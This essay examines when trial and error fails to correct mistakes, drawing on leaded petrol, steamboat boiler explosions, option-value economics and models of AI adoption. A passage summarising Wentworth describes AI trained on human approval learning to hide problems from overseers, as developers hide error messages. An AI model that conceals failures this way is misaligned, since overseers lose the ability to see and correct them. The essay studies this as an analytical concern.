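Leaded petrol also worked. A small amount of tetraethyl lead made car engines run more smoothly, and drivers could tell the difference at once. Companies first added it to fuel in 1922, according to the review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) dates its sale to drivers from 1923. By the 1970s almost all the petrol in the world contained it. Algeria, the last country to use leaded petrol in cars, used up its supply in July 2021 (Kannampilly, 2021, *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*). Some light aircraft still burn leaded fuel, the subject of *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK*.

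McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that more than 170 million living Americans had high exposure to lead as small children. Their modelled total loss as of 2015 was about 824 million IQ points, or roughly 2.6 points for each of about 320 million people. *Childhood Lead-Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At-Risk Housing Nationwide* attributes the whole loss to leaded petrol, though lead paint probably contributed. UNEP cites an estimate that banning the fuel prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year worldwide.

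Nobody could have seen this harm by testing the fuel in an engine. A child who loses three IQ points looks like any other child, and nobody knows what she would have scored otherwise. The damage is permanent and takes years to show. Tests at high doses would also have been misleading. In a study of young children described in the review of aviation fuel, most of the IQ loss came at lead levels too low to make anyone visibly ill. IQ fell by an estimated 7.4 points as lead in the blood rose from zero to 10 micrograms per decilitre, and by only 2.5 more between 10 and 30.

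Tracing the harm to petrol was harder still. In the 1970s epidemiologists linked lead in children's blood to lower IQ and disturbed behaviour, and identified petrol as the main source in the environment. *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA* summarises the reply from the industry's trade body, which argued that lead did harm only at around 80 micrograms per decilitre, that the body could get rid of smaller amounts, and that children took in most of their lead from paint. Comparison was difficult because few people had escaped exposure. According to Duke Today's *20th century lead exposure damaged American mental health* (2024), almost everyone born in the United States in the 1960s and 1970s breathed harmful amounts of lead from exhaust.

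Leaded petrol is an imperfect example of unanticipated harm, however. Doctors in Brisbane had described the effects of lead on children's nerves in the early 1890s. In the 1920s, workers handling tetraethyl lead at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, fell ill with convulsions, and five died. Production paused briefly, and the people who resumed it knew that the additive could kill, even if they could not know how traces of it in the air would affect children. The harm was therefore partly due to what Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want an immediate result so much that they disregard other consequences.

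Leaded gasoline is stronger evidence that trial and error can fail to correct its own mistakes. Whatever the companies knew in 1925, decades of daily use by millions of drivers did not reveal the harm from low-level exposure. Researchers found it by measuring lead in children's blood and comparing it with their test scores, which nobody would have done without already suspecting lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency began to phase the fuel down in 1975, half a century after the first sales.

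### Hidden problems, unasked questions and misleading measures

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2022) uses leaded petrol to illustrate a more general claim about iterative design. Engineers in most fields work this way, trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth describes several ways this fails even when nobody is in a hurry.

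People may hide the problems that trial and error is meant to correct. In Wentworth's example, a software executive sees too many error messages on her dashboard and pays developers to reduce the number. The easiest way is to stop the program from reporting errors, which leaves customers with as much trouble as before but hides it from the executive. This can happen without any developer intending to deceive her, because the scheme rewards a drop in messages whatever the reason. Wentworth thinks that training AI models on human approval has the same effect. Organisations create such incentives all the time, and he argues that they usually find out through a disaster. They have survived, he says, because until recently few disasters were large enough to prevent anyone from learning afterwards.

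People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI model for a cheap fusion generator that anyone can build in a garage. It works perfectly, and plans spread round the world before anyone asks whether the design could also be used to make a bomb. Testing how well it generated power would not have led anyone to ask. Advice doesn't always help, because people may be unable to judge it. Wentworth describes a medieval lord who watches an enemy prepare gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One adviser might tell him the powder will explode and another that the ceremony lets people see distant places, and he lacks the background to judge between them. He could try the recipe himself, but he would be mixing explosives he does not understand. He would also struggle to choose better advisers, because he would need some expertise to recognise an expert.

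Finally, the measure may replace the goal. Wentworth borrows an example from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different speeches and count which ones work, but there is no comparable count for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her. Similarly, a police force can quickly learn how to reduce reported crime, but some of the methods it learns may work by discouraging people from reporting it.

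This kind of failure is a problem for the five conditions themselves. The police force's feedback is visible, prompt, traceable, informative and survivable, but it is only about reports. Trial and error can correct only what people have agreed to count as failure, and someone has to decide that by other means.

Commenters on the post objected that it treats iteration as either working or failing, when feedback comes in degrees. They argued that some fields get better information than others, or more chances to use it, and that people can often restate a hard problem so that they can test parts of it. Wentworth agreed that making hidden problems visible is one of the main ways to make progress. Another commenter suggested that what matters is how many attempts people get before a deadline or an irreversible catastrophe, because iteration may find a solution too late.

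Past cases support the commenters. The F-1's engineers used bombs to trigger instabilities instead of waiting for them, which let them study an erratic failure several times a week. Laboratory guinea pigs made scurvy easier to study, and blood tests did the same for lead. In each case, people needed a little theory to get better feedback. They had to suspect that a disturbance could set off the wave, that diet caused scurvy, or that small amounts of lead mattered. So a field that fails the five conditions today may meet them later, but someone needs an idea of what the failure would look like before they can build a test for it.

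### What a run of successes proves

Often the feedback people get is that nothing has gone wrong. People naturally grow more confident with each success, and some of that confidence is justified, but much less than most suppose.

Suppose each trial fails independently with the same unknown probability p. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long run of successes would be unlikely if p were large. Statisticians commonly set the limit at one chance in twenty and solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than this, n trials would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time.

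| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 24 | 12% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The space shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew before *Challenger*. That record alone could not rule out a failure rate as high as about 12 per cent, though the best estimate may be much lower. The record was consistent with both Feynman's estimate of 1 in 50, based on the history of other rockets, and the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. To establish the managers' figure by flying, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or one a day for about 800 years.

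The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same, so if people improve the design between trials, the earlier trials may no longer count.

The rule also applies to running time. An F-1 injector design of 1963 ran for a total of 11,040 seconds, about three hours, and never became unstable by itself. A Saturn V launch used five engines for about two and a half minutes, or 750 engine-seconds. If an instability is equally likely to begin in any second, the test record puts an upper bound of about 18 per cent on the chance that at least one engine would go unstable during a launch. The engineers learned more from a few bombs, because the design did not reliably recover from them. The next design ran for 38,798 seconds with no spontaneous instability, which still gives an upper bound of nearly 6 per cent.

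The bombs were so useful because engineers assumed that instability begins with a disturbance that the chamber either damps or amplifies. If so, they could create the disturbance themselves and watch how the chamber responded. An engine that settled every time should then be safe, as long as nothing in flight disturbed it more than the bomb did. They also timed each recovery, so they could see a design getting worse before it failed outright. Without some such theory, people who want to show that a failure is rare have little choice but to keep counting how often it happens.

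### Why an explorer who tries everything comes to grief

Counting trials can check an existing method, but someone who wants to be sure of finding the best method has to keep trying new ones, which is dangerous in its own way. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about this danger in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They studied reinforcement learners, which are programs that choose an action, receive a reward between 0 and 1, and use the result to choose better next time. They dropped an assumption common in such research, that the learner can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake.

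They asked what happens to a learner that meets a standard called *asymptotic optimality*. In any environment that follows computable rules, including rules that involve chance, the learner's expected future reward must, in the long run, approach the best that anyone could achieve from the situation it is in at that point. The standard is lenient in that a learner that has fallen into a pit with no exit still meets it if it does as well as possible there. But the learner must meet the standard in every such environment, so it cannot rule any of them out beforehand.

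The theorem needs one assumption about the learner's actual environment, which Cohen and his colleagues call "No Heaven": the learner cannot secure nearly maximal reward for ever. Under this assumption, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the learner eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities with any fixed chance of bringing it about. If the event is the learner's own destruction, then the learner is either destroyed or reaches a point where it could no longer destroy itself if it tried. Cohen and his colleagues call the latter "incapacitated", because for a person or an advanced machine in the real world, it would mean losing most ordinary abilities, since people can hurt themselves even with something as simple as a pen.

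The key step in the proof is to show that the learner must keep trying everything. Suppose the learner passes a lever in a corridor infinitely often, but pulls it five times and then never again. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the sixth pull, and then give the maximum reward for ever. Nothing the learner has seen can distinguish the two. In the second environment, the learner gives up a perfect future every time it leaves the lever alone, so it is not approaching the best possible result. But the standard requires it to approach that result in every environment. It must therefore pull the lever a sixth time, and by the same reasoning a seventh, and so on without end. The same argument applies to any sequence of actions that a computer could carry out.

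If each pull has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the learner, it survives 300 pulls with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. This is the 3/n rule with n = 300. The chance of survival approaches zero as the pulls continue. The proof gives a slightly weaker version of the same result for a weaker standard, which requires only that performance be optimal on average over time.

The theorem concerns the infinitely long run and does not establish how soon disaster comes. It also does not describe most human experimenters, who dismiss nearly all the possibilities that such a learner has to keep testing. One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though he worried that he might be missing something wonderful. He stayed alive but gave up any guarantee of ending with the best possible life.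 The theorem proves that, in a world with lasting dangers, no schedule of experiments would have preserved both his safety and that guarantee.

The theorem does not apply to a learner that gives up the guarantee, which is easier to do with some prior knowledge. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a learner that starts with probabilities for different possible worlds and maximises its expected reward. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky one gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the learner thinks this date is as likely to come as not. It discounts rewards by 10 per cent per step. Trying the risky action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for always playing safe, so the learner tries it. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever give a reward has fallen to 1 in 103. Another attempt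 then has a lower expected value than playing safe, so the learner stops, and it will never find out if it was wrong.

An agent can also leave the exploring to someone else. The paper's own design, Mentee, acts on its current beliefs most of the time and hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn a lot by watching. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help increasingly rarely. Cohen and his colleagues tested it in a simulated ten-by-ten grid where some squares paid rewards and others were traps with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and higher than three asymptotically optimal learners, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control in about 7 per cent of its steps.

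Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and Mentee can still walk into a trap when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. The mentor in the grid simulation had been told where the traps were. Outside a simulation, a mentor must have learned this from a theory or from what happened to earlier explorers.

Other designers let a learner explore only where it can probably return to where it was, or only in states similar to ones it has already seen. Someone still has to judge which steps are reversible and which states are similar. Cohen and his colleagues point out that parents make such judgements for years, arranging a child's surroundings so that she might break an arm but not her neck. Parents can do this because they already know a good deal about dangers such as stairs and roads.

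## When it pays to wait and learn first

Premise 4 depends on whether what people learn while waiting for a theory is worth more than what they lose by waiting. In the 1970s, economists found a way to compare the two for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, showed that when people do something irreversible, they give up the chance to use what they learn later.

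### A worked decision

Suppose an intervention has a 90 per cent chance of a gain of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of irreversible harm of 60. The expected value of acting now is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3, so someone who could never learn any more should go ahead.

Now suppose a study costing 2 always reveals the danger if there is one. People who wait for the result go ahead only if the intervention is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.

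Real studies miss things. If the study detects a real danger with probability d and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 60 − 2 = 1 + 6d

This is more than 3 only if d is above one third. A fairly crude theory, like Dr Cockburn's idea that drying spinach destroyed something in it, can therefore be worth waiting for. False alarms make waiting less attractive. A study that detects every danger but also wrongly flags 45 per cent of safe interventions as dangerous is worth slightly less than no study.

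If people could stop the harm once it had reached 5, acting now would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5, which is more than even the perfect study would be worth.

| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Never act | 0 |
| Study first, detecting one danger in five | 2.2 |
| Act now | 3 |
| Study first, detecting half of dangers | 4 |
| Study first, detecting every danger | 7 |
| Act now, when people can stop the harm at 5 | 8.5 |

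Someone without a theory may have no basis for the figure of 10 per cent, but the decision doesn't depend on it much. With the other numbers unchanged, the perfect study is worth its cost whenever the chance of harm is between 1 in 30 and 4 in 5. So people who disagree about whether the chance is 5 per cent or 50 per cent can still agree to wait for the study.

### What an irreversible act gives up

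In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997), Fisher restated the 1974 result in a simple form. Someone can develop a piece of land now or decide later, and by then will know whether development is worthwhile. Let X be the net benefit of acting, which is still uncertain, and let 0 be the benefit of leaving things alone. The value of being able to decide later is then

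average of max(X, 0) − max(average of X, 0)

The first term is what people get if they learn X and then choose, and the second is what they get if they choose without learning it. In the worked decision these are 9 and 3, so the difference is 6. The difference can never be negative, because people can always ignore what they learn. Arrow and Fisher called it *quasi-option value* because economists already used "option value" for a different quantity.

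The result does not depend on people disliking risk. Someone who cares only about averages should still pay up to 6 for perfect information. The mistake Arrow and Fisher identified is to replace an uncertain future benefit with its average and then decide as if nobody would ever learn more. Fisher admits that analysts, himself included, have done this for generations.

It is right to go ahead with an irreversible project now if the benefits it brings during the waiting period are large enough. Many people took the result to mean that such projects should always wait, but Fisher and Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed this. In the worked decision, if acting now instead of waiting for the study brings an extra benefit worth more than 4, people should act now, even though one time in ten they will cause a harm they cannot undo.

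Delay is also useless if nobody learns anything from it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, stresses this and discusses global warming as a hard case. Some people argue for postponing expensive controls until the science improves, because money spent on them cannot be recovered. But the planet keeps warming in the meantime, and some of the damage from warming is irreversible too. Irreversibility alone therefore does not settle whether to act or wait.

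It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that ordinary questions about what the forest was worth mattered considerably more. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents valued waiting a year to learn more at over 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvements. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong support in the laboratory for Henry's version of the result, in which people who expect to learn more choose a less irreversible position today. However, the experiment is evidence of how people choose, and the case for waiting depends on the arithmetic.

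In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly describes one form of precaution as paying a premium to keep things as they are while people gather information. In the worked decision, this premium, which is the cost of the study plus the benefits lost during the delay, should never exceed 6.

### Collingridge and Wildavsky

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people face a dilemma when they try to control a technology. Early on, they can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

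Suppose an early study would detect only one danger in five. Waiting is then worth 2.2, less than the 3 from acting now, so a sensible person acts. The danger becomes obvious to anyone years later, after much of the harm has happened, even though the person calculated correctly.

Collingridge's advice for dealing with this problem was to prefer technologies that people can still change after discovering a mistake. He did not expect better forecasting to solve it. The numbers provide some support for his advice, because being able to stop the harm at 5 adds 5.5 to the value of acting now, while the perfect study adds only 4. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock make a related argument about AI. They urge governments to keep as many options open as they can because technology often changes faster than the law.

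However, people can stop the harm at 5 only if they notice it, trace it to its cause and act in time, which are also conditions for learning from failure. A technology that is easy to abandon can still do permanent damage before people abandon it, as leaded petrol did.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more hostile to waiting. In *Searching for Safety* (1988) he attacked the demand for "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new until they can show it will do no harm. He argued that people become safer largely by making mistakes and learning from them, so a rule that prevents every mistake also prevents much of the learning. It also harms the people the new thing would have helped, who are rarely counted because nobody can identify them.

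If regulators forbid the intervention in the worked decision until someone proves it safe, and no available study can prove it, the intervention never happens. The rule is worth 0, compared with 3 for going ahead. If people could have stopped the harm at 5, the rule loses 8.5. Delay can also remove the opportunity to act. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, notes that an action available today may not be available later in any similar form.

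A 1980 article in the magazine *Regulation*, archived online by the Cato Institute, applies the argument to a whole society. It credits most of the rise in life expectancy over the previous 150 years to higher living standards, and concludes that safety rules that make people much poorer will shorten their lives. That may be true of very expensive rules, but someone has to show that each rule costs enough to have this effect.

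Wildavsky accepted precaution against dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent. For other dangers he preferred resilience, the ability to absorb damage and recover from it. This is good advice for most of what people try, including the F-1 injectors, which engineers could not have made stable without failures, but not where recovery is impossible. When the harm is irreversible and equal to 60, and a good study is available for 2, acting and learning from the result is worth 3, while waiting is worth 7. He is right that someone must count the people harmed by delay, but they may not outnumber the people harmed by haste.

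### A model of gradual adoption

People can often adopt a technology in one place and hold it back in another, rather than only choosing between acting now and waiting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model how fast an economy should adopt a technology in this way.

The model has many sectors, which all start with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The main example of the new technology is generative AI. It may also have harmful uses, which a disaster would reveal at some unknown date. Sectors using the new technology at that point may be unable to switch back, and any that are stuck with it suffer damage from then on. The damage grows with the technology's capabilities, because a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

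A sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output now > μ × λ × η × (value of the old output lost for good + value of the lasting net damage)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back. Both values in the brackets are sums over all future years, discounted to the present. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and adoption becomes more attractive. The sectors where damage would be smallest adopt first.

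In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of a disaster at 20 per cent. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back to the old one, and the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Applying their formula to two growth rates for the new technology gives these results.

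| Years without a disaster | Chance that a disaster is coming | Adoption if the new technology grows 2.6% a year | Adoption if it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The better technology starts to spread a little sooner, but the economy takes longer to adopt it fully because faster growth also increases the possible damage. At 3.8 per cent a year, the damage grows almost as fast as the discount rate shrinks it, so harm in the distant future counts nearly as much as harm today. The gains lost to a few years' delay are small compared with the enormous future gains if no disaster happens. If the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth instead favours faster adoption.

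In this model, unregulated firms adopt the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. A social media company, for example, might profit from AI that fills its platform with disinformation, even if that is disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each sector can correct both problems. Regulators who cannot set such taxes can still improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a certain date and letting firms in other sectors choose when to adopt it.

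The precise timetable deserves little confidence because it depends on several guesses at values that, according to Acemoglu and Lensman, nobody knows. A deeper problem is how people in the model learn. When the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, no sector uses it for about the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance of a disaster falls from 20 per cent to about 9 per cent. This happens because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster, if one is coming, will become apparent at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. For most technologies this is hard to believe. If nobody uses a machine for 18 years, there are no trials of it, so the 3/n rule gives no upper limit on how often it fails.

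Acemoglu and Lensman call the assumption a simplification and defend it by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They also say early use might teach people about the dangers, in which case it could make sense to experiment in a few sectors first.

### Learning only from use

Economists had argued about the same assumption forty years earlier. In 1984 A. Myrick Freeman, and separately J. R. Miller and F. Lad, objected that Arrow and Fisher's result fails if people can learn about a project only by starting it. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that having to start a project to learn about it strengthens the case for doing some of it. An oil company, for example, cannot tell whether there is enough oil under the sea off California without drilling exploratory wells. But they thought such cases were less common than their critics implied. Biologists can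 study a forest's plants as possible sources of new medicines without anyone clearing the forest.

They also asked how much development it takes to learn something. Freeman had assumed that any amount, however small, would reveal everything. If so, people need to develop only a little and can leave the rest until they know the answer.

Suppose people in the worked decision can first run a pilot at a tenth of full size, which brings a tenth of the gain or harm and always reveals any danger. If the pilot succeeds, they complete the intervention and gain 10 in all. If it fails, they lose 6 and stop. The expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4, more than the 7 from waiting for a perfect study. This is the best case for Wildavsky's argument, since people learn from a small error and avoid a large one.

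A pilot can fail to help if it is too small to reveal the danger, as when an antibiotic is tested for resistance on only ten patients. It can also fail because the harm may spread beyond the trial. If someone releases a foreign fish into one pond and it escapes into a river, the pilot has already done the full damage. Either failure brings the value back down to 3, the same as acting now, so someone has to judge whether a trial can be contained before it begins.

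Recent work on AI has divided along similar lines. Joshua Gans argued in 2025 that if regulators learn about harms from real-world use, faster adoption is generally better, because people discover the harms sooner and can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger when they can reverse it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that regulators choose between releasing an algorithm at once and testing it in a restricted setting. After a test, the regulator would release the algorithm to the public or withdraw it, depending on the results.

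*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. In its model, a company can learn by using a technology on a larger scale or by letting time pass at the current scale. Sometimes it needs both, as when a side effect appears only after many people have used a product for a long time. Expanding is risky because the company cannot scale back afterward, and waiting delays the benefits.

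Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator revises as it learns more. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it ran the company itself using only its own information, and sets the cap at that path. The company knows at least as much as the regulator but gives too little weight to harm, so if it stays below the cap, it has probably learned something worrying or expects to learn more soon. They prove that society does at least as well under this cap as it would with the regulator in charge. No other policy guarantees a better result in the worst case, whatever the company knows privately. Under some technical conditions, this is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon.

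People can also use the time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to include this, assuming that harms are at least as hard to fix at a larger scale as at a smaller one. How long to wait then depends partly on how much safety research will achieve, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines the uncertainty about that.

A speed limit on a technology works well only if the regulator has some estimate of how dangerous the technology is and some way of telling whether the danger is appearing. A regulator of leaded petrol in the 1930s who watched only for drivers falling ill would have seen nothing wrong and raised the limit every year.

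## Whether useful technology has needed theory first

Waiting for a theory helps only if people can find it before they use the technology it explains. In December 2017 two machine learning researchers disagreed publicly about whether that ever happens. Ali Rahimi of Google said in an award speech at NIPS, the field's main conference, that machine learning had become "alchemy". According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, he credited alchemists with metallurgy, glass-making and various medicines, but noted that they had also believed they could make gold. He did not want health care and public debate to depend on systems whose builders could not explain them.

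The next day Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers had almost always built things before anyone had the theory. The telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He said this happens because theorists like simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. If that is generally true, premise 4 will often fail, because nobody will work on the theory until the technology is in use.

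LeCun thought that insisting on theory had held his field back, because researchers had dropped neural networks for more than ten years when nobody could prove that training them would settle on a good answer, although in practice it often did. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* replied that the lit area is a sensible place to start if you want to understand the terrain and not just find the keys.

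Within hours Rahimi replied, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, that he was asking for less than LeCun supposed. He agreed that alchemical methods speed up the work, and he did not want mathematics for its own sake. He wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" so that researchers could discuss small building blocks as well as whole models. LeCun liked the idea but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks exist, since nobody has found a general formula for the motion of three bodies under gravity either. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues later proposed removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still worked. Feynman similarly argued for testing a rocket engine's turbine blades before assembling the whole engine.

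LeCun's list gives the order of events. To test premise 4, we also need to know whether people could have learned enough beforehand to avoid the harm, and what they would have had to give up to do so. The answers are rather different for the steam engine and the aeroplane, both of which are on his list.

### Steam boilers

Steam engines did come before the theory. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, and Sadi Carnot, a French engineer, published the first general theory of heat engines in 1824. By then steamboats had been running commercially in the United States for seventeen years, and their boilers had been exploding for at least eight.

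The first deadly steamboat explosion happened on the Ohio River in June 1816, and 230 American steamboats blew up over the next three decades, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Estimates of the death toll differ. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites a historian's figure of 3,270 between 1816 and 1848. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) gives two lower counts for roughly the same years, 2,563 from a steamboat captain and 2,221 from a 1993 review.

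A boat on the western rivers carried a row of iron boilers. Pipes called flues carried hot gas from the fire through the water, which covered them by only about an inch. The engine drove the pump that refilled the boilers, so the pump stopped when the boat docked, while the fire kept burning. As the water level fell, the exposed flues could become red-hot and weak. Most explosions happened at or near a dock.

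Steamboat engineers knew that explosions followed low water, but they did not know why. One popular theory was that hot metal split water into oxygen and hydrogen, and that the hydrogen exploded. Witnesses reported a blue flame. Others blamed electricity. A third theory was that cold water turned into steam all at once when it touched overheated metal. James Renwick, a professor in New York, thought that opening the safety valve could also set off an explosion. An engineer who believed these last two ideas had reasons not to refill a boiler that was running dry or open its safety valve, which were the two most obvious remedies.

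In February 1830 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people at Memphis. The US Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a society in Philadelphia that promoted the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers explode. Alexander Dallas Bache, who supervised the work, estimated that his list of experiments would cost about $1,500.

His team built a small glass boiler, to watch the water, and a larger one of iron. When they injected water into a boiler full of very hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more. They showed that the water did not split into hydrogen and oxygen. The team also burst boilers in an abandoned quarry by raising the pressure slowly, because many steamboat men believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could burst one. Other members measured how heat affected the strength of iron and copper.

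These results, published in 1836 and 1837, supplied much of the theory that steamboat engineers had lacked. The Institute obtained it cheaply, without risking passengers and without needing Carnot's thermodynamics. Chemists and mechanics seem to have been capable of the same experiments in 1816. People could have had a useful theory of boilers much earlier, but nobody paid for it until explosions had been killing people for fourteen years. The delay fits LeCun's account of what attracts theorists, but that hardly shows it was necessary.

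Having the theory did not help much at first. The Institute's report had a separate print run of only 500 copies, according to Langlois and colleagues. Congress passed a safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed at least 150 people, but the law did not tell inspectors what to check. A new report in 1849 included long extracts from the Institute's findings and had a print run of 10,000.

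A stricter law followed in 1852. It required a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with, and a yearly test in which inspectors pumped water into each boiler at one and a half times its working pressure. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler splits under the test without exploding. A committee in Philadelphia had recommended both a locked valve and pressure tests in 1817, as Invention & Technology describes. The committee could not explain why boilers exploded, but it had noticed that gunmakers test their barrels and thought boilermakers should do the same. The state legislature ignored its recommendations. So some of the best precautions needed almost no theory, and the law did not require them until thirty-five years after the committee proposed them.

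Langlois and colleagues also used estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled on the western rivers to calculate how the risk changed. Their yearly rates, averaged over four periods, were as follows.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1834–38 | 2.3 | 25 |
| 1847–51 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 1856–60 | 0.2 | 3 |

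The risk per mile fell to about an eighth between 1825 and 1850, but people at the time had a different impression. One man wrote to Scientific American that disasters had been "constantly on the increase" before the law of 1852. He was right about their number, since the same estimates imply about 4 explosions in 1825 and 16 in 1850, but people travelled over thirty times as far in 1850.

Much of this progress came from trial and error. Mechanics cut shafts more accurately, made boilers easier to clean and, shortly before 1852, began fitting a separate pump, the "doctor", that could refill the boilers at the dock. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend in explosions past 1852, and the real rate for 1853 to 1860 was a little over 60 per cent lower than their projection. They credit the law, and especially its pressure tests, with much of the difference. But the new pumps and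 better water gauges spread at about the same time, so nobody can cleanly separate their effects from the law's.

The government also tried a remedy that relied more on theory. Bache believed that overheating was the root cause of explosions, and therefore that a safety device should respond to heat and not to pressure. The inventor Cadwallader Evans developed this idea into a "safety guard", which contained an alloy that would melt at a chosen temperature and raise an alarm. By 1855 the Treasury had put it on hundreds of steamboats.

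Engineers in St Louis objected that alloys made from the same recipe melted at different temperatures, and that the metal with the lower melting point melted long before the whole mixture did. The government's own chemist failed to make a reliable alloy for high-pressure boilers. Many engineers also resented the inventor's monopoly, and some tied the guards down. In 1859 the *Princess* exploded with a guard on every boiler. Bernhardt thinks nobody will ever be able to judge how well the device could have worked. Bache had a reasonable theory of boilers, but nobody had an adequate theory of the alloy, and regulators acted as if the boiler theory covered the alloy too.

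### The Wright brothers

The Wright brothers flew in December 1903 without knowing why a wing lifts. Martin Kutta in Germany had published an early version of the modern explanation in 1902, and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia developed it a few years later, but the Wrights used neither man's work. LeCun's example is correct to that extent.

They did have a formula, which earlier experimenters had used for years:

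lift = k × wing area × speed² × C

Here k is a constant for the pressure of air, and C depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind. The usual value of k was 0.005, with lift in pounds, area in square feet and speed in miles per hour. The brothers took their values of C from a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer who had made about two thousand glides before a crash killed him in 1896.

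In the summer of 1901 the Wright brothers' second glider lifted far less than they had calculated. They eventually concluded that k, the air pressure constant in their lift equation, should be about 0.0033 instead of 0.005. For a wing of 290 square feet, a wind of 20 miles an hour and a lift coefficient of 0.5, the old value gives 290 pounds of lift and the new one 191. The glider and its pilot weighed about 240 pounds, so the error could determine whether it stayed up.

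That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end. They tried up to 200 small metal wings in it and measured several dozen of them carefully. Their balance compared the lift on each wing with the pressure of the same wind on flat plates, so small changes in the wind's speed cancelled out and they could find C without knowing k. They learned that long, narrow wings did better than short, wide ones. Their 1901 glider had a span of 22 feet and a depth of 7, and they gave the next one a span of 32 feet and a depth of 5.

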